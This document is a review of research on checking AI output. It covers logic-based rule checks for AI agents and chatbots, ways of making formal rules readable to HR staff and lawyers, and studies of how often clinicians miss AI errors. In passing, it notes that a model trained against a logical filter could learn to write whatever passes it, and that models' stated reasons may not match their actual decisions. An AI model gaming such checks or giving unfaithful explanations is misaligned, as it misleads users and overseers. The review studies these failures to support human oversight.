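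The perfect score was on the easiest task, because a rule that requires a serial number can catch an empty field but not a wrong number. Detection gets worse as the content gets closer to ordinary prose. The system missed 28 percent of the invented statements, and those may matter most when a court reads the report.

The expert therefore still has to review everything. He timed three reports with HAIMEDA and three without it. With HAIMEDA, writing took half as long and research took a third less time, but the final review took twice as long. Overall, he saved 30 percent of his time. This is only a rough indication, since it comes from one person and six reports. Sigloch and Benzmüller did not measure automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when one's own judgment or other evidence should overrule it. The longer review suggests that the expert was not simply signing the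 drafts, though he might become less careful after reviewing a hundred of them.

Actions may be easier to check than prose. When an AI agent issues a refund, it sends another program a command with named fields, such as the customer and the amount, so there is less language to interpret. In December 2026, AWS released a preview of Greenlight, a service for checking agents' actions. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that a language model drafts the rules from a company's documents and records. Automated reasoning then flags conflicts between the rules, and staff approve the result. Before accepting a change, staff can see which of the agent's past actions it would have blocked, so a manager can judge the change without knowing formal logic.

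Greenlight blocks forbidden actions, while Automated Reasoning checks only report their findings. Greenlight also runs outside the agent's software, so the agent cannot switch it off. But rules can only be applied to the information provided. If an agent wrongly records that a passenger was denied boarding, a mistaken refund can still satisfy every rule.

### Valid answers that mislead

Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness Is Not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, object that an answer can follow from true premises and still mislead people. They start from one fact, that tariffs for France will go up by 10 percent. These statements all follow from it in standard logic:

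| Statement that follows | What readers tend to infer |
|---|---|
| Tariffs for either France or some other European countries will go up 10% | Other countries may be affected |
| If interest rates do not decrease, tariffs for France will go up 10% | If rates do decrease, the tariffs will not go up |
| If tariffs for France do not go up, French goods will flood the market | If the tariffs do go up, they will not |

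The original fact doesn't support the inferences on the right. The second statement follows because a true claim stays true when any condition is added. The third follows because its condition is false, and in standard logic a false condition implies anything.

The park's chatbot can also give an answer that is valid but misleading. "If you come in the low season, you qualify for the senior discount" is valid because seniors qualify all year, but a visitor who reads it might put off a summer trip for no reason. This could happen without any intent to deceive, since a model that revises rejected answers by adding conditions could easily add an unnecessary one.

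Chan and colleagues propose using language models to detect such problems, since these models often reason as people do. In their method, called claim expansion, a model lists what readers are likely to infer from a statement and a logical system checks each inference. The statement gets a lower score if many of the inferences do not follow. Chan and colleagues argue for the method but report no experiment. The method could also penalise harmless statements. They give the example of a statement that the US Federal Reserve may raise interest rates by 0.5 percent. People sensibly infer that it may not do so, although this does not follow logically.

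They consider several replies to their objection. One is to show users the logical derivation and let them decide. They answer that many users won't read derivations or won't notice what is misleading in them, which seems right for customers of a park or an airline. They also consider the reply that people who want to mislead prefer simple false statements to elaborate true ones, and answer that an automated system could learn to write whatever gets past the filter. This risk deserves attention wherever developers train or revise a model against a logical check.

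They also reject adding a second test to the logical one, because the combination would still refuse reasonable inferences that are not strictly valid. For a service that already refuses 85 percent of right answers, a few more refusals may be acceptable. A solver could run one such test itself by deleting each condition from an approved answer and checking whether the rest still follows. "You qualify for the senior discount" follows without the low-season condition, so the solver should remove that condition. The same test would shorten "France or some other European countries" to "France". The AWS service would already refuse the third tariff statement as "Impossible", because the statement's condition contradicts a known fact.

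Deleting words does not help when the problem is something the answer leaves out. "As a senior who uses no credits, you get a 40 percent discount" is valid and has no unnecessary condition. But a visitor in the low season would expect to pay $22.50 before tax, and the processing fee makes it $32.50. Claim expansion could work well here, because a language model could predict this expectation and the solver would find that it contradicts the rules. If the service refused an answer only when a likely inference contradicts the rules, it would also avoid penalising harmless statements. However, it would miss inferences that are merely unsupported, such as the one about tariffs for other countries.

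## Making formal rules readable to domain professionals

A logical check inherits every mistake made in translating the rules into logic. The people best placed to find those mistakes, such as HR managers and lawyers, usually can't read logic. But they can judge a rule when it is presented as template-based English sentences, example cases, a case where two candidate rules give different results, or a summary of everything the rule permits.

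### One clause, three possible rules

An invented staff handbook contains this clause: "Employees who were on sick leave or parental leave for more than 12 weeks may carry over all their unused leave. Others may carry over up to five days." A language model that translates the clause into logic could produce any of these rules:

| Name | Who may carry over everything |
|---|---|
| Separate | `sickWeeks > 12 or parentalWeeks > 12` |
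| Any sickness | `sickWeeks > 0 or parentalWeeks > 12` |
| Combined | `sickWeeks + parentalWeeks > 12` |

The any-sickness rule applies "for more than 12 weeks" only to parental leave. The HR manager knows the company meant the combined rule, but she can't read the formulas.

### Template English

Template English puts a rule into a fixed sentence pattern. A common pattern from software testing is Given-When-Then:

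- Given an employee who was on sick leave or parental leave for more than 12 weeks
- When the leave year ends
- Then the employee may carry over all unused leave

The manager will probably approve this because it repeats the handbook. It also fits all three rules, so her approval doesn't show which one the chatbot will use. A template filled in from the formula would show more of the rule, such as "more than 0 weeks of sick leave", but she would still have to notice the zero.

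Hassani, Sabetzadeh and Amyot (2025), in *From Law to Gherkin*, had two language models turn 30 Canadian food-safety provisions into Gherkin test scenarios. Ten software students at the University of Ottawa rated the 60 results, with two raters for each. All 120 ratings for clarity were in the top two of five categories, as were 94 percent of those for completeness. The study had no reference answers, so the ratings reflect the students' impressions. In the paper's example, a provision requires whole-egg products to meet a separate standard as well as limits on water and bacteria, but neither model wrote a scenario that tests the separate standard. The students reported some omissions and invented content. A food inspector might have found more, but no inspectors or lawyers took part.

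Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people, including members of the public and logic researchers, whether rules for a robot were valid, meaning that they would always lead to a win in a game of capture the flag. The rules appeared as formulas, indented English or decision trees. Average accuracy was 45 percent, and the format made no significant difference. Half the rules were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50 percent. When a rule allowed the robot's team to lose, participants were wrong more often than right, and they were almost as confident in wrong answers as in right ones. An HR manager knows her leave policy much better than these people knew the game, but the result is a reason not to assume that putting a formal rule into English is enough to make it understood.

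Explanations written by a language model have a similar weakness. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026), six models translated 15 software requirements into a logic for statements about time and explained each formula in plain English for non-specialists. About three quarters of the 450 formulas were right, but only 5 of the 30 for a requirement that allows manual override except under two conditions. A typical wrong formula allowed the override when neither condition held but didn't forbid it when either did. The leave clause could be mistranslated in the same way. If the translation drops the second sentence, a payroll program that lets everyone carry over all their leave still satisfies the translated rule. The researchers judged the formulas themselves, without any non-specialists, so it is unknown whether the explanations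 would help anyone notice such an error.

### Example cases

Example cases let the manager judge results for particular people. Suppose Omar took 14 weeks of parental leave, Mia took no sick or parental leave, and both have nine unused days. All three rules give Omar nine days and Mia five, so these two cases can't show whether the wrong rule was chosen.

*Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (Cunha and Macedo, 2025) measured how many test cases it takes to catch mistakes in formal specifications. GPT-5 wrote cases from 43 English requirements for small systems, such as a university course database. The researchers ran the cases against thousands of wrong specifications that students had written for the same requirements. With one case that should satisfy the requirement and one that should break it, an average of 38 percent of the wrong specifications went undetected.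 With five of each, the figure fell to 6.4 percent. These averages leave out requirements for which GPT-5 got any case wrong.

In the main test, 96 percent of GPT-5's cases were right, but some of its errors were systematic. One requirement was "A professor cannot teach colleagues", where "colleagues" meant professors who teach a course together. GPT-5 took it to mean all other professors, as many students had. As with Amazon's generated tests, a model that writes both the rule and the cases can repeat the same error in both, so someone who knows the university has to confirm the expected results. The study didn't test how well people do this, since the only human work it used was the students' specifications.

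### Cases on which two rules differ

A solver can find more informative cases by searching for values for which two candidate rules give different results. For the separate and any-sickness rules, it might find an employee with two weeks of sick leave. A language model can turn this into a question: "Lena had flu for two weeks and has nine unused days. Can she carry over all nine?" The manager says no, which eliminates the any-sickness rule. She has found an error that the template hid, without analysing the grammar.

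The solver could just as well have picked an employee with eight weeks of sick leave and eight of parental leave. The manager would say yes, because the company adds the two together to get 16 weeks. Only the any-sickness rule gives that answer, so the program would keep it. Everyone with even one sick day could then carry over everything. One answer is enough to find the right rule only if one of the two candidates is right. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) uses a single case to choose between two translations of a programmer's requirement. Its experiments replaced the user with a program that had access to the right answer, so they don't show how well people would choose.

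Starting with more candidates reduces this risk. If the combined rule is also a candidate, the two answers above rule out all the others. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a system that can start with millions of candidate rules, such as rules for a robot that fetches and delivers objects. The user labels sequences of events as acceptable or not, and the system discards every rule that disagrees with a label. If each sequence splits the remaining candidates evenly, 20 labels reduce a million rules to one. However, a single mistaken label makes the system discard the right rule.

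In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (Vernie and Grabmair, 2026), nine language models each formalized ten provisions of EU law. A solver found the cases on which two versions of the same provision disagreed, and a language model wrote a selection of these cases as short stories. Of the 304 pairs of versions with enough in common to compare, about half disagreed on at least one case.

In one story, a company sells police forces a system that infers people's race from their faces. Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans such systems, with an exception that mentions both lawfully acquired biometric data and law enforcement. Four models' versions of the rule prohibited the system and four allowed it, depending on whether they exempted any police use or only use with lawfully acquired data. The European Commission and civil-society groups also read the exception differently. A lawyer who reads this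 story knows which question needs deciding, even if she can't settle it.

The comparison can't reveal an error that all the versions share. No lawyers reviewed the stories, and Vernie and Grabmair didn't measure whether each story matched the solver's case. If a story leaves out a condition, the lawyer may correctly answer a question about a different case.

### Summaries of everything a rule permits

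A permission summary states the combined effect of all the rules. If another clause bars temporary staff from carrying over leave, the summary under the any-sickness rule would read "Permanent employees who took any sick leave, or more than 12 weeks of parental leave, may carry over everything." The manager would probably object to "any sick leave" at once.

Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, present a tool called PolicySummarizer, which does this for the policies that control access to files in cloud services:

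1. Convert the policy into a state machine that accepts exactly the requests the policy allows.
2. Extract a pattern that describes the names of all accessible files.
3. Have a language model shorten the pattern.
4. Count the possible file names, up to a length limit, that fit both patterns, and divide by the number that fit at least one. If this score is below the user's threshold, show the exact pattern instead.

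In one example, a musician wants to share only certain songs and lyrics. The exact pattern is more than 4,000 characters long, while the shortened one describes two sets of files and has a perfect score of 1. Across 746 policies for Amazon, Microsoft and Google services, the average score was 0.93, and about 92 percent of the shortened patterns matched exactly.

A summary can score just below 1 and still have a serious omission. If the total length of a path is limited, a folder has about 95 times as many possible file names as a folder whose name is one character longer. A summary that covered only the folder with the shorter name would score 0.99, even if the other held the payroll. Vatsa and colleagues sensibly advise requiring a score of 1 for high-stakes reviews.

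They also tested the tool on 41 graduate students and current or former software engineers recruited through their own networks. In an audit task, participants had to find out what a policy allowed. The policy contained several restrictive statements and one broad statement that opened every storage folder. In a change review, they compared two policies and listed the access that the new one added or removed. Everyone did each task first with the raw policy code and then with PolicySummarizer.

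| Subtask | Right with raw code (of 41) | Right with PolicySummarizer (of 41) |
|---|---|---|
| Audit: list everything accessible | 25 (61.0%) | 41 (100%) |
| Audit: give an example outside the intended folder | 29 (70.7%) | 35 (85.4%) |
| Change review: list added access | 18 (43.9%) | 39 (95.1%) |
| Change review: list removed access | 16 (39.0%) | 38 (92.7%) |

The last row shows that the tool helped people avoid false alarms. The two policies in that task allowed the same access, so the right answer was that nothing had changed. The paper describes this result as a gain of more than 50 percentage points in "fault detection", but the first row, with a gain of 39 points, is better evidence about finding faults. The difference in the second row could be due to chance.

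Some of the improvement may come from doing each task twice. Vatsa and colleagues estimate that repetition alone would have raised the last row to about 28 or 29 correct answers, well below 38, so the tool probably accounts for most of the improvement. The study's participants had moderate experience with Amazon's cloud and were used to technical notation, so the result is harder to apply to an HR manager who can't read the raw code at all. She could gain even more from a summary, but only if it were written in ordinary sentences.

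### When lawyers check formalized law

*Code-ifying the Law*, by Escher, Bilik and colleagues, reports that flawed translations of law into software have ended children's healthcare and led to fraud charges against innocent people. Few studies test whether lawyers can find such flaws.

The developers of *Catala*, a programming language for law, tested whether 18 French law graduate students who had never programmed could check its code. The students read code for part of a US tax section in which the developers had reversed a comparison, writing "≥" for "≤". After ten minutes of reading and a 15-minute question session, seven students said they could certify that the code matched the law exactly, but only two of the seven had spotted the bug. The developers call this result very encouraging after a two-hour introduction, but five students were ready to certify faulty code. The students didn't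 know US tax law, so specialists might do better. An example case would probably have exposed the bug, because reversing a comparison changes its result for every value except the limit.

The *Catala* developers recommend that a lawyer and a programmer work through the statute together, so the programmer can ask about an ambiguity as soon as it comes up. They don't expect lawyers to write code or check it alone. In the French agencies they studied, lawyers usually write a specification first and programmers code from it later, often after hours of phone calls to clarify it. The *Catala* version of French family benefits also exposed an error in existing software, which had wrongly applied an income cap to one-child families in overseas territories.

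*Eiger* (2022) reports on three similar pairings of an engineer with an expert, one each for international tax rules, the EU's carbon border levy and UK value-added tax. All three experts were confident that the code matched the regulation. Nobody planted an error to see whether they would catch it, and given the *Catala* result, their confidence is weak evidence that it did match.

Lawyers' time is probably best spent on the provisions that models get wrong most often. In *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026), one AI agent formalized parts of the EU's data protection law and four others checked the results before human reviewers, including legal experts, assessed them. The agents did well on rules with explicit triggers but worse on absolute rights, narrow exceptions and duties that someone breaks by doing nothing.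 Most failures came from how the agents had represented the law, and a check for logical consistency wouldn't catch those.

### The cost of vetting and of changes

Pairing a lawyer with a programmer is slow. The *Catala* team needed four two-hour sessions to formalize about 15 percent of the tax section. At that pace, the whole section would take about 53 hours of both people's time, although the rest may go faster, since the first sessions covered the core exceptions. Checking example cases takes less time, but ten cases for each of 60 handbook rules would still take the HR manager five hours at 30 seconds per case. Vetting the airline policy in Amazon's test also took several hours.

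Some of this work can be done earlier. *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (2026) compared AI-written decision models with 95 already in use under Dutch environmental law. Giving the AI a list of each model's required inputs and outputs made its models 37 to 54 percent more similar to those in use. Legal experts would have to supply those lists, and the paper still describes human verification as essential.

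Every policy change requires repeating some of the vetting, but comparing the old and new rules can limit how much. PolicySummarizer can list what a new version allows that the old one didn't, and what it no longer allows. Vernie and Grabmair suggest using their method on a statute before and after an amendment. If the company lowered the limit for combined leave from 12 weeks to eight, the summary would be "Employees with more than eight and up to 12 weeks can now carry over everything, and nobody loses." Any other difference would mean the new translation had altered a rule the company didn't amend.

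The company can also save the manager's answers about Omar, Mia and Lena and rerun those cases automatically after every change. She then only has to look at the cases whose results changed. Recording her reasons also helps, because whoever handles the next change may not know why eight weeks of sick leave and eight of parental leave count as 16.

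## How well clinicians detect AI errors

A staff handbook can settle most questions about leave, but a doctor who asks a chatbot how to treat a patient has no document that settles whether the answer is right. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, divides the doctor's check into three steps:

1. Does the cited source exist, and does it contain the information?
2. Did the AI interpret the source correctly, including its limits and the kinds of patients it left out?
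3. Does the conclusion follow from the evidence as a whole, and does it suit this patient?

In an invented example, a chatbot recommends a blood thinner for an 82-year-old woman with poor kidney function and cites a trial in which the drug prevented strokes. The trial exists and did find this, so the answer passes the first step. It fails the second because the trial excluded people with poor kidney function. Even if the trial had included them, the answer might fail the third step, because the woman has fallen twice this month and blood thinners make falls more dangerous.

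### Which steps a program can do

The first step is the easiest to automate. A program can look up a cited source and search it for a quoted sentence. If the answer paraphrases the source, a language model has to compare the two, and it can also make mistakes. *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models* describes a method in which GPT-4o splits each nursing note into single claims and checks each one against the transcript of what the nurse said.

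Software can help with the second step, but less reliably. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, a model that reviewed 213 prescriptions gave false information about 42 of them, such as a wrong dose or an invented drug interaction. When the researchers gave it the relevant reference information, it made errors on only 10. Eight of those errors concerned drug interactions, mostly in prescriptions for more than two drugs, where the model had to combine information from several package inserts.

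The third step still needs a clinician. The review *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* concludes that automated measures can catch obvious errors but cannot judge whether a response is clinically appropriate. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that in a test in Nairobi, 50 of 1,469 AI responses (3.4 percent) contained false or made-up information. In one type of error, the system flagged an oxygen saturation of 95 percent as abnormal, although slightly low readings are normal in Nairobi because it is about 1,800 metres above sea level. Someone could write a rule to account for altitude, but only after noticing the problem.

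### How many errors doctors miss

Ashoo describes a September 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine* that tested whether junior clinicians could find the hallucinations, or made-up statements, in medical information from GPT-4o. They found 15.8 percent of the hallucinations, and 13 percent of the clinicians found none. The clinicians were no better at finding errors that could do more harm. The cases were simulated, and experienced doctors might find more. Ashoo doesn't report how many correct statements the clinicians wrongly flagged, which matters because a reviewer can find every error by rejecting everything.

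A review this weak removes little risk. If 3.4 percent of a tool's answers contained an error, as in Nairobi, and reviewers caught 15.8 percent of those errors, 2.9 percent of answers would still be wrong after review. The same detection rate would also weaken the evidence from Utah's acne pilot, where 500 cases with no errors found would support an upper limit of 3.8 percent on the error rate, rather than 0.6 percent.

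*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial published in *NEJM AI* in April 2026, tested 44 fully qualified physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional resources. The researchers gave half the physicians recommendations without errors and put serious errors into three of the six recommendations for the other half.

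| Measure | Advice without errors | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score (main outcome) | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

Ashoo reports 76 percent accuracy against 90 percent. Those figures are correct, but they come from the second row, a secondary outcome. Both rows understate the effect of a wrong recommendation because they average over all six cases. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases with good advice, it made the right diagnosis in only about 62 percent of the cases with bad advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that about 70 percent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. The physicians who did read the bad advice therefore probably did even worse.

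The trial had no group without AI, so it measures the harm of bad advice compared with good advice and can't show whether the physicians would have been better off with no advice. Real systems should be wrong much less often than half the time. Every participant had taken the AI course, so the trial can't support Ashoo's claim that the course made no difference to automation bias. It shows only that the course was not enough to prevent it.

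Experience helps clinicians detect AI errors to some extent. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists, the best-performing group, fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

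### Learning from patients who contradict the AI

A doctor who misses an AI's error when reading its output might still notice it later, when patients do not respond as the AI predicted. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 of them highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 less sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether that patient recovered. At the end, the physician rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

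The labels were meaningless, because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
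| Rated effectiveness, "less sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the average physician left about 13 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients untreated. Treatment would have raised each patient's chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, so the label prevented between six and seven recoveries in that group. Withholding the drug from "highly sensitive" patients prevented fewer than two.

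In the second experiment, the physicians thought an ineffective drug worked, but the AI labels explain only part of that mistake. People often credit a useless treatment when most patients recover anyway, and the physicians rated the drug far too highly even for patients the AI had labeled less sensitive. The labels account for the 20-point gap between the two groups.

Neither experiment had a group without labels or with labels from a human expert. An earlier version with members of the public, which did not emphasise AI, gave similar results, so people may put similar trust in any official-looking classification. The participants also knew nothing else about the disease, and the researchers did not tell them whether anyone had tested the AI. Vinas and colleagues accept that following the labels could have been reasonable in that situation, but this is a weaker defence of the final ratings,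 because the physicians had seen 60 outcomes by then. The participants came from an online platform and said they were physicians, and a doctor treating real patients would know much more about each one.

### Whether explanations help

In a 2023 experiment published in *JAMA*, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether doctors are less likely to accept wrong AI advice when they can see the reasons for it. The 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure, and some got predictions from a deliberately biased AI model. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that clinicians were right 61.7 percent of the time with the biased model and 63.9 percent when it also explained its predictions. The difference was not statistically significant.

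*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the same experiment and reports that clinicians' accuracy fell by 9.1 points when they saw biased predictions with explanations. The two accounts together imply that clinicians scored 73.0 percent without AI, and that their accuracy fell by 11.3 points when they saw biased predictions without explanations. The explanations did not make accuracy worse, but they did not reliably help clinicians notice the bias either.

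Language models give more fluent explanations, which affect experts and non-experts differently. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an August 2026 study in *Nature Medicine*, in which nearly 800 people diagnosed skin conditions with AI advice. For laypeople, explanations from a language model raised accuracy by about 13 percent when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21 percent when the AI was wrong. If these are percentage points, laypeople's accuracy improves on average as long as the AI is wrong less than 38 percent of the time, since 13 × 0.62 is about 21 × 0.38. Even then, the AI could persuade some people to ignore a melanoma.

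In the same study, primary care physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong. Medical students deferred more to bad advice than experienced doctors did. Physicians also deferred more to the AI's suggestion when they saw it before forming their own opinion, especially when it came with an explanation. A hospital could therefore ask doctors to enter their own diagnosis first, which would take extra time but wouldn't require changing the model.

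A randomized trial by Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, had similar results for beginners. Misleading explanations made 111 medical students less accurate, while correct explanations did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation. The format of the explanation also matters, since radiologists in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues did best with step-by-step reasoning. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), which summarizes such experiments, concludes that almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad.

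One likely reason is that a language model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) tested this with language models that decide whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial. When a model rejected a patient, the researchers edited the patient's record so that the stated reasons no longer applied, then ran the model again. If those were the real reasons, the model should have accepted the patient the second time. The best of the six systems did so in 65.0 percent of cases and the worst in 26.6 percent. A clinician found that about 80 percent of a sample of the edits were valid, so faulty edits explain some of the failures, but probably not most. A doctor who carefully checks a model's stated reasons may therefore be checking something that had no effect on its decision.

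### Tools that show evidence or disagreement

The same paper presents VERDICT, a system that gives its reasons with each decision. A language model translates the trial's entry criteria and the patient's record into logic, and an SMT solver decides whether the patient qualifies. Suppose a trial requires normal kidney function and no use of insulin. The patient's kidney function is too low, and the record has no entry for insulin. VERDICT marks the kidney result as observed and the absence of insulin as an assumption. It rejects the patient and reports the smallest change that would reverse the decision, in this case a normal kidney result. The clinician can correct the assumption and run VERDICT again.

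VERDICT with GPT-5-mini agreed with the official judgment on 84 percent of 363 patient-trial pairs. Of its 59 disagreements, 31 came from assumptions about missing information and only 10 from mistakes in translating the text into logic. The system shows its assumptions, so clinicians have a chance to find the most common kind of error.

Koh, Kang and colleagues (2026) designed CHORAL to help psychiatrists anticipate how a patient will be doing in about two weeks, using data from the patient's phone. Four AI agents each assess one of depression, anxiety, stress and sleep before seeing the others' conclusions. A fifth agent combines the assessments, the first four review the result, and the psychiatrist can see where they disagreed. The third tool, AICare, estimates risks for kidney patients and pregnant women. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*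 (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) describes how clinicians can follow a patient's risk over time and click on any point to see the test results behind it.

Clinicians generally liked these tools, but there is much less evidence that the tools helped them find errors:

| Tool | Clinicians | What they preferred or reported | Measured effect on their accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERDICT | 1 | Preferred its explanations in 24 of 32 comparisons | None reported |
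| CHORAL | 22 | Easier to find grounds for a challenge: 5.07 out of 7, against 4.45 with a single agent | None reported |
| AICare | 16 | More confidence: 3.71 out of 5, against 3.29 without AI | 72.5%, against 62.5% without AI (8 clinicians, not significant) |

The VERDICT comparison suggests that a high rating for an explanation is a poor guide to whether the decision is right. The researchers chose the cases so that VERDICT's decision disagreed with the reference label in half of them. In one set of 16 cases, the clinician still gave VERDICT's explanations an average of 4.94 out of 5 for decision support and never preferred the other system's explanation, even in the four cases where only the other system's decision matched the label. The labels came from a panel of language-model judges and may sometimes be wrong, and an explanation can be clear even when the decision is wrong.

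CHORAL made many errors for its users to find. Its forecasts were about as accurate as assuming that nothing would change (0.673 against 0.672, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5). It caught 118 of 295 cases in which a patient got worse, while assuming no change would catch none. Only 29 percent of its alerts were right. Several psychiatrists said that a disagreement between agents sent them back to the patient's data. Another was reassured that the answer had been "checked from several angles" and probably wouldn't read every exchange. Koh and colleagues warn that all the agents run on the same model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. They also say that the ratings do not show whether clinicians relied on the system when it was right and overruled it when it was wrong.

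AICare's study measured accuracy, but on very few cases. Eight kidney specialists and nurses each assessed five patients with the tool and five without it, which works out to 29 correct assessments out of 40 with it and 25 out of 40 without. The five senior clinicians improved from 56 to 80 percent, while the three juniors fell from 73 to 60 percent. Neither change was statistically significant because the groups were so small. Clinicians' confidence rose significantly, which is a problem if accuracy doesn't rise with it. However, one chief physician noticed that the tool had named digestive disease as a risk when the patient's value for it was zero, which she could see only because the tool displayed the data.

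There is better evidence for a simpler warning. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in which 72 physicians trained in AI diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on three other language models' ratings of the advice. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other physicians (95 percent confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9).

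The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from the effect of the benchmark figure. Planted errors may also be unusually easy for other models to spot. If several models share a misconception, the light could turn green for a wrong answer, and doctors might trust that answer more than they would have without a light.

### Trials in which AI support helped

Experiments that plant errors are designed to find harm. Trials with ordinary advice have had more favourable results, though these vary. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76 percent, compared with 74 percent for those with only conventional resources, which was not a significant difference. Doctors can also wrongly reject correct advice. The model alone scored 16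 percentage points higher than the physicians with conventional resources, so those who had the model must have ignored much of its good advice or never asked for it.

Later trials were more encouraging. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, GPT-4 modestly improved how physicians handled patient care tasks in a randomized trial, and other work suggests larger benefits when doctors get training or the AI is part of a collaborative process. *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), KAUST's announcement of a talk on a series of such studies, says that AI can significantly improve diagnosis but that physicians remain vulnerable when it errs.

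Some evidence suggests that doctors in real clinics don't simply copy the AI. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial of a chatbot that patients used before seeing a specialist. The researchers trained a program to distinguish the notes of doctors whose patients had used the chatbot from other doctors' notes, and it did hardly better than chance. The researchers call this compelling evidence against direct adoption of the chatbot's content. The result does make wholesale copying unlikely, but the notes as a whole would probably have looked much the same if doctors had accepted an occasional wrong suggestion.

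These results are possible even if doctors miss most of the tool's mistakes, because a tool that is usually right can still improve the average diagnosis. The gain would then depend mainly on the tool's accuracy. A hospital should not count the doctor's review as a strong second safeguard unless it has tested how well doctors catch the tool's errors.

### The FDA's independent-review criterion

US law relies on the doctor's review when it exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The independent-review condition, one of the conditions for this exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, is meant to keep clinicians from relying primarily on the software. A company can still sell software that fails this condition, but the FDA can regulate it as a device. Software that analyses medical images is a device whether or not it meets the condition, so the mammogram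 product in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues could not have used this exemption.

The FDA's January 2026 guidance advises flagging missing patient information, which fits some of the findings. Missing information caused most of VERDICT's disagreements, and a doctor can hardly correct an assumption they don't know about. Excluding urgent decisions also makes sense, because they leave a doctor no time for the three steps.

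The criterion concerns whether clinicians can review a recommendation, while the experiments measure whether they find its errors. The physicians in the *NEJM AI* trial had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, conventional resources and training in evaluating AI output. Bad advice still misled them, even though they had a better chance to review it than many doctors get at work. The results of Jabbour and colleagues suggest that a good explanation of the basis for the software's advice might not have prevented this.

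A developer could test the review directly by planting errors in the recommendations. Suppose 20 clinicians each read 50 recommendations, five of them with planted errors, and together catch 80 of the 100 errors. If the results are independent, the true detection rate is probably between 71 and 87 percent. The developer should also count how many of the 900 correct recommendations the clinicians rejected. Clinicians who know they are being tested may be more careful than usual, so their detection rate in ordinary work could be lower. Even so, the test would be much better evidence of independent review than a description of the training data.

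### What juries think of doctors who overrule AI

Doctors who do find an error have to be willing to overrule the AI, and the law may discourage them. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports on simulated malpractice cases about radiologists who missed something on a scan. In one case the patient had a brain bleed and suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other the patient died of lung cancer. The researchers varied what the AI had found:

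- When the AI had flagged the brain bleed and the radiologist had not, 72.9 percent of mock jurors sided with the patient. In the lung cancer case, the figure was 78.7 percent.
- When the AI had also missed the problem, fewer jurors sided with the patient.
- When jurors learned the AI's error rate, fewer of them ruled against the radiologist.

Bettelheim gives no percentages for the last two groups, so the first two figures don't show how much the AI's disagreement added. Many jurors might have sided with a badly injured patient anyway.

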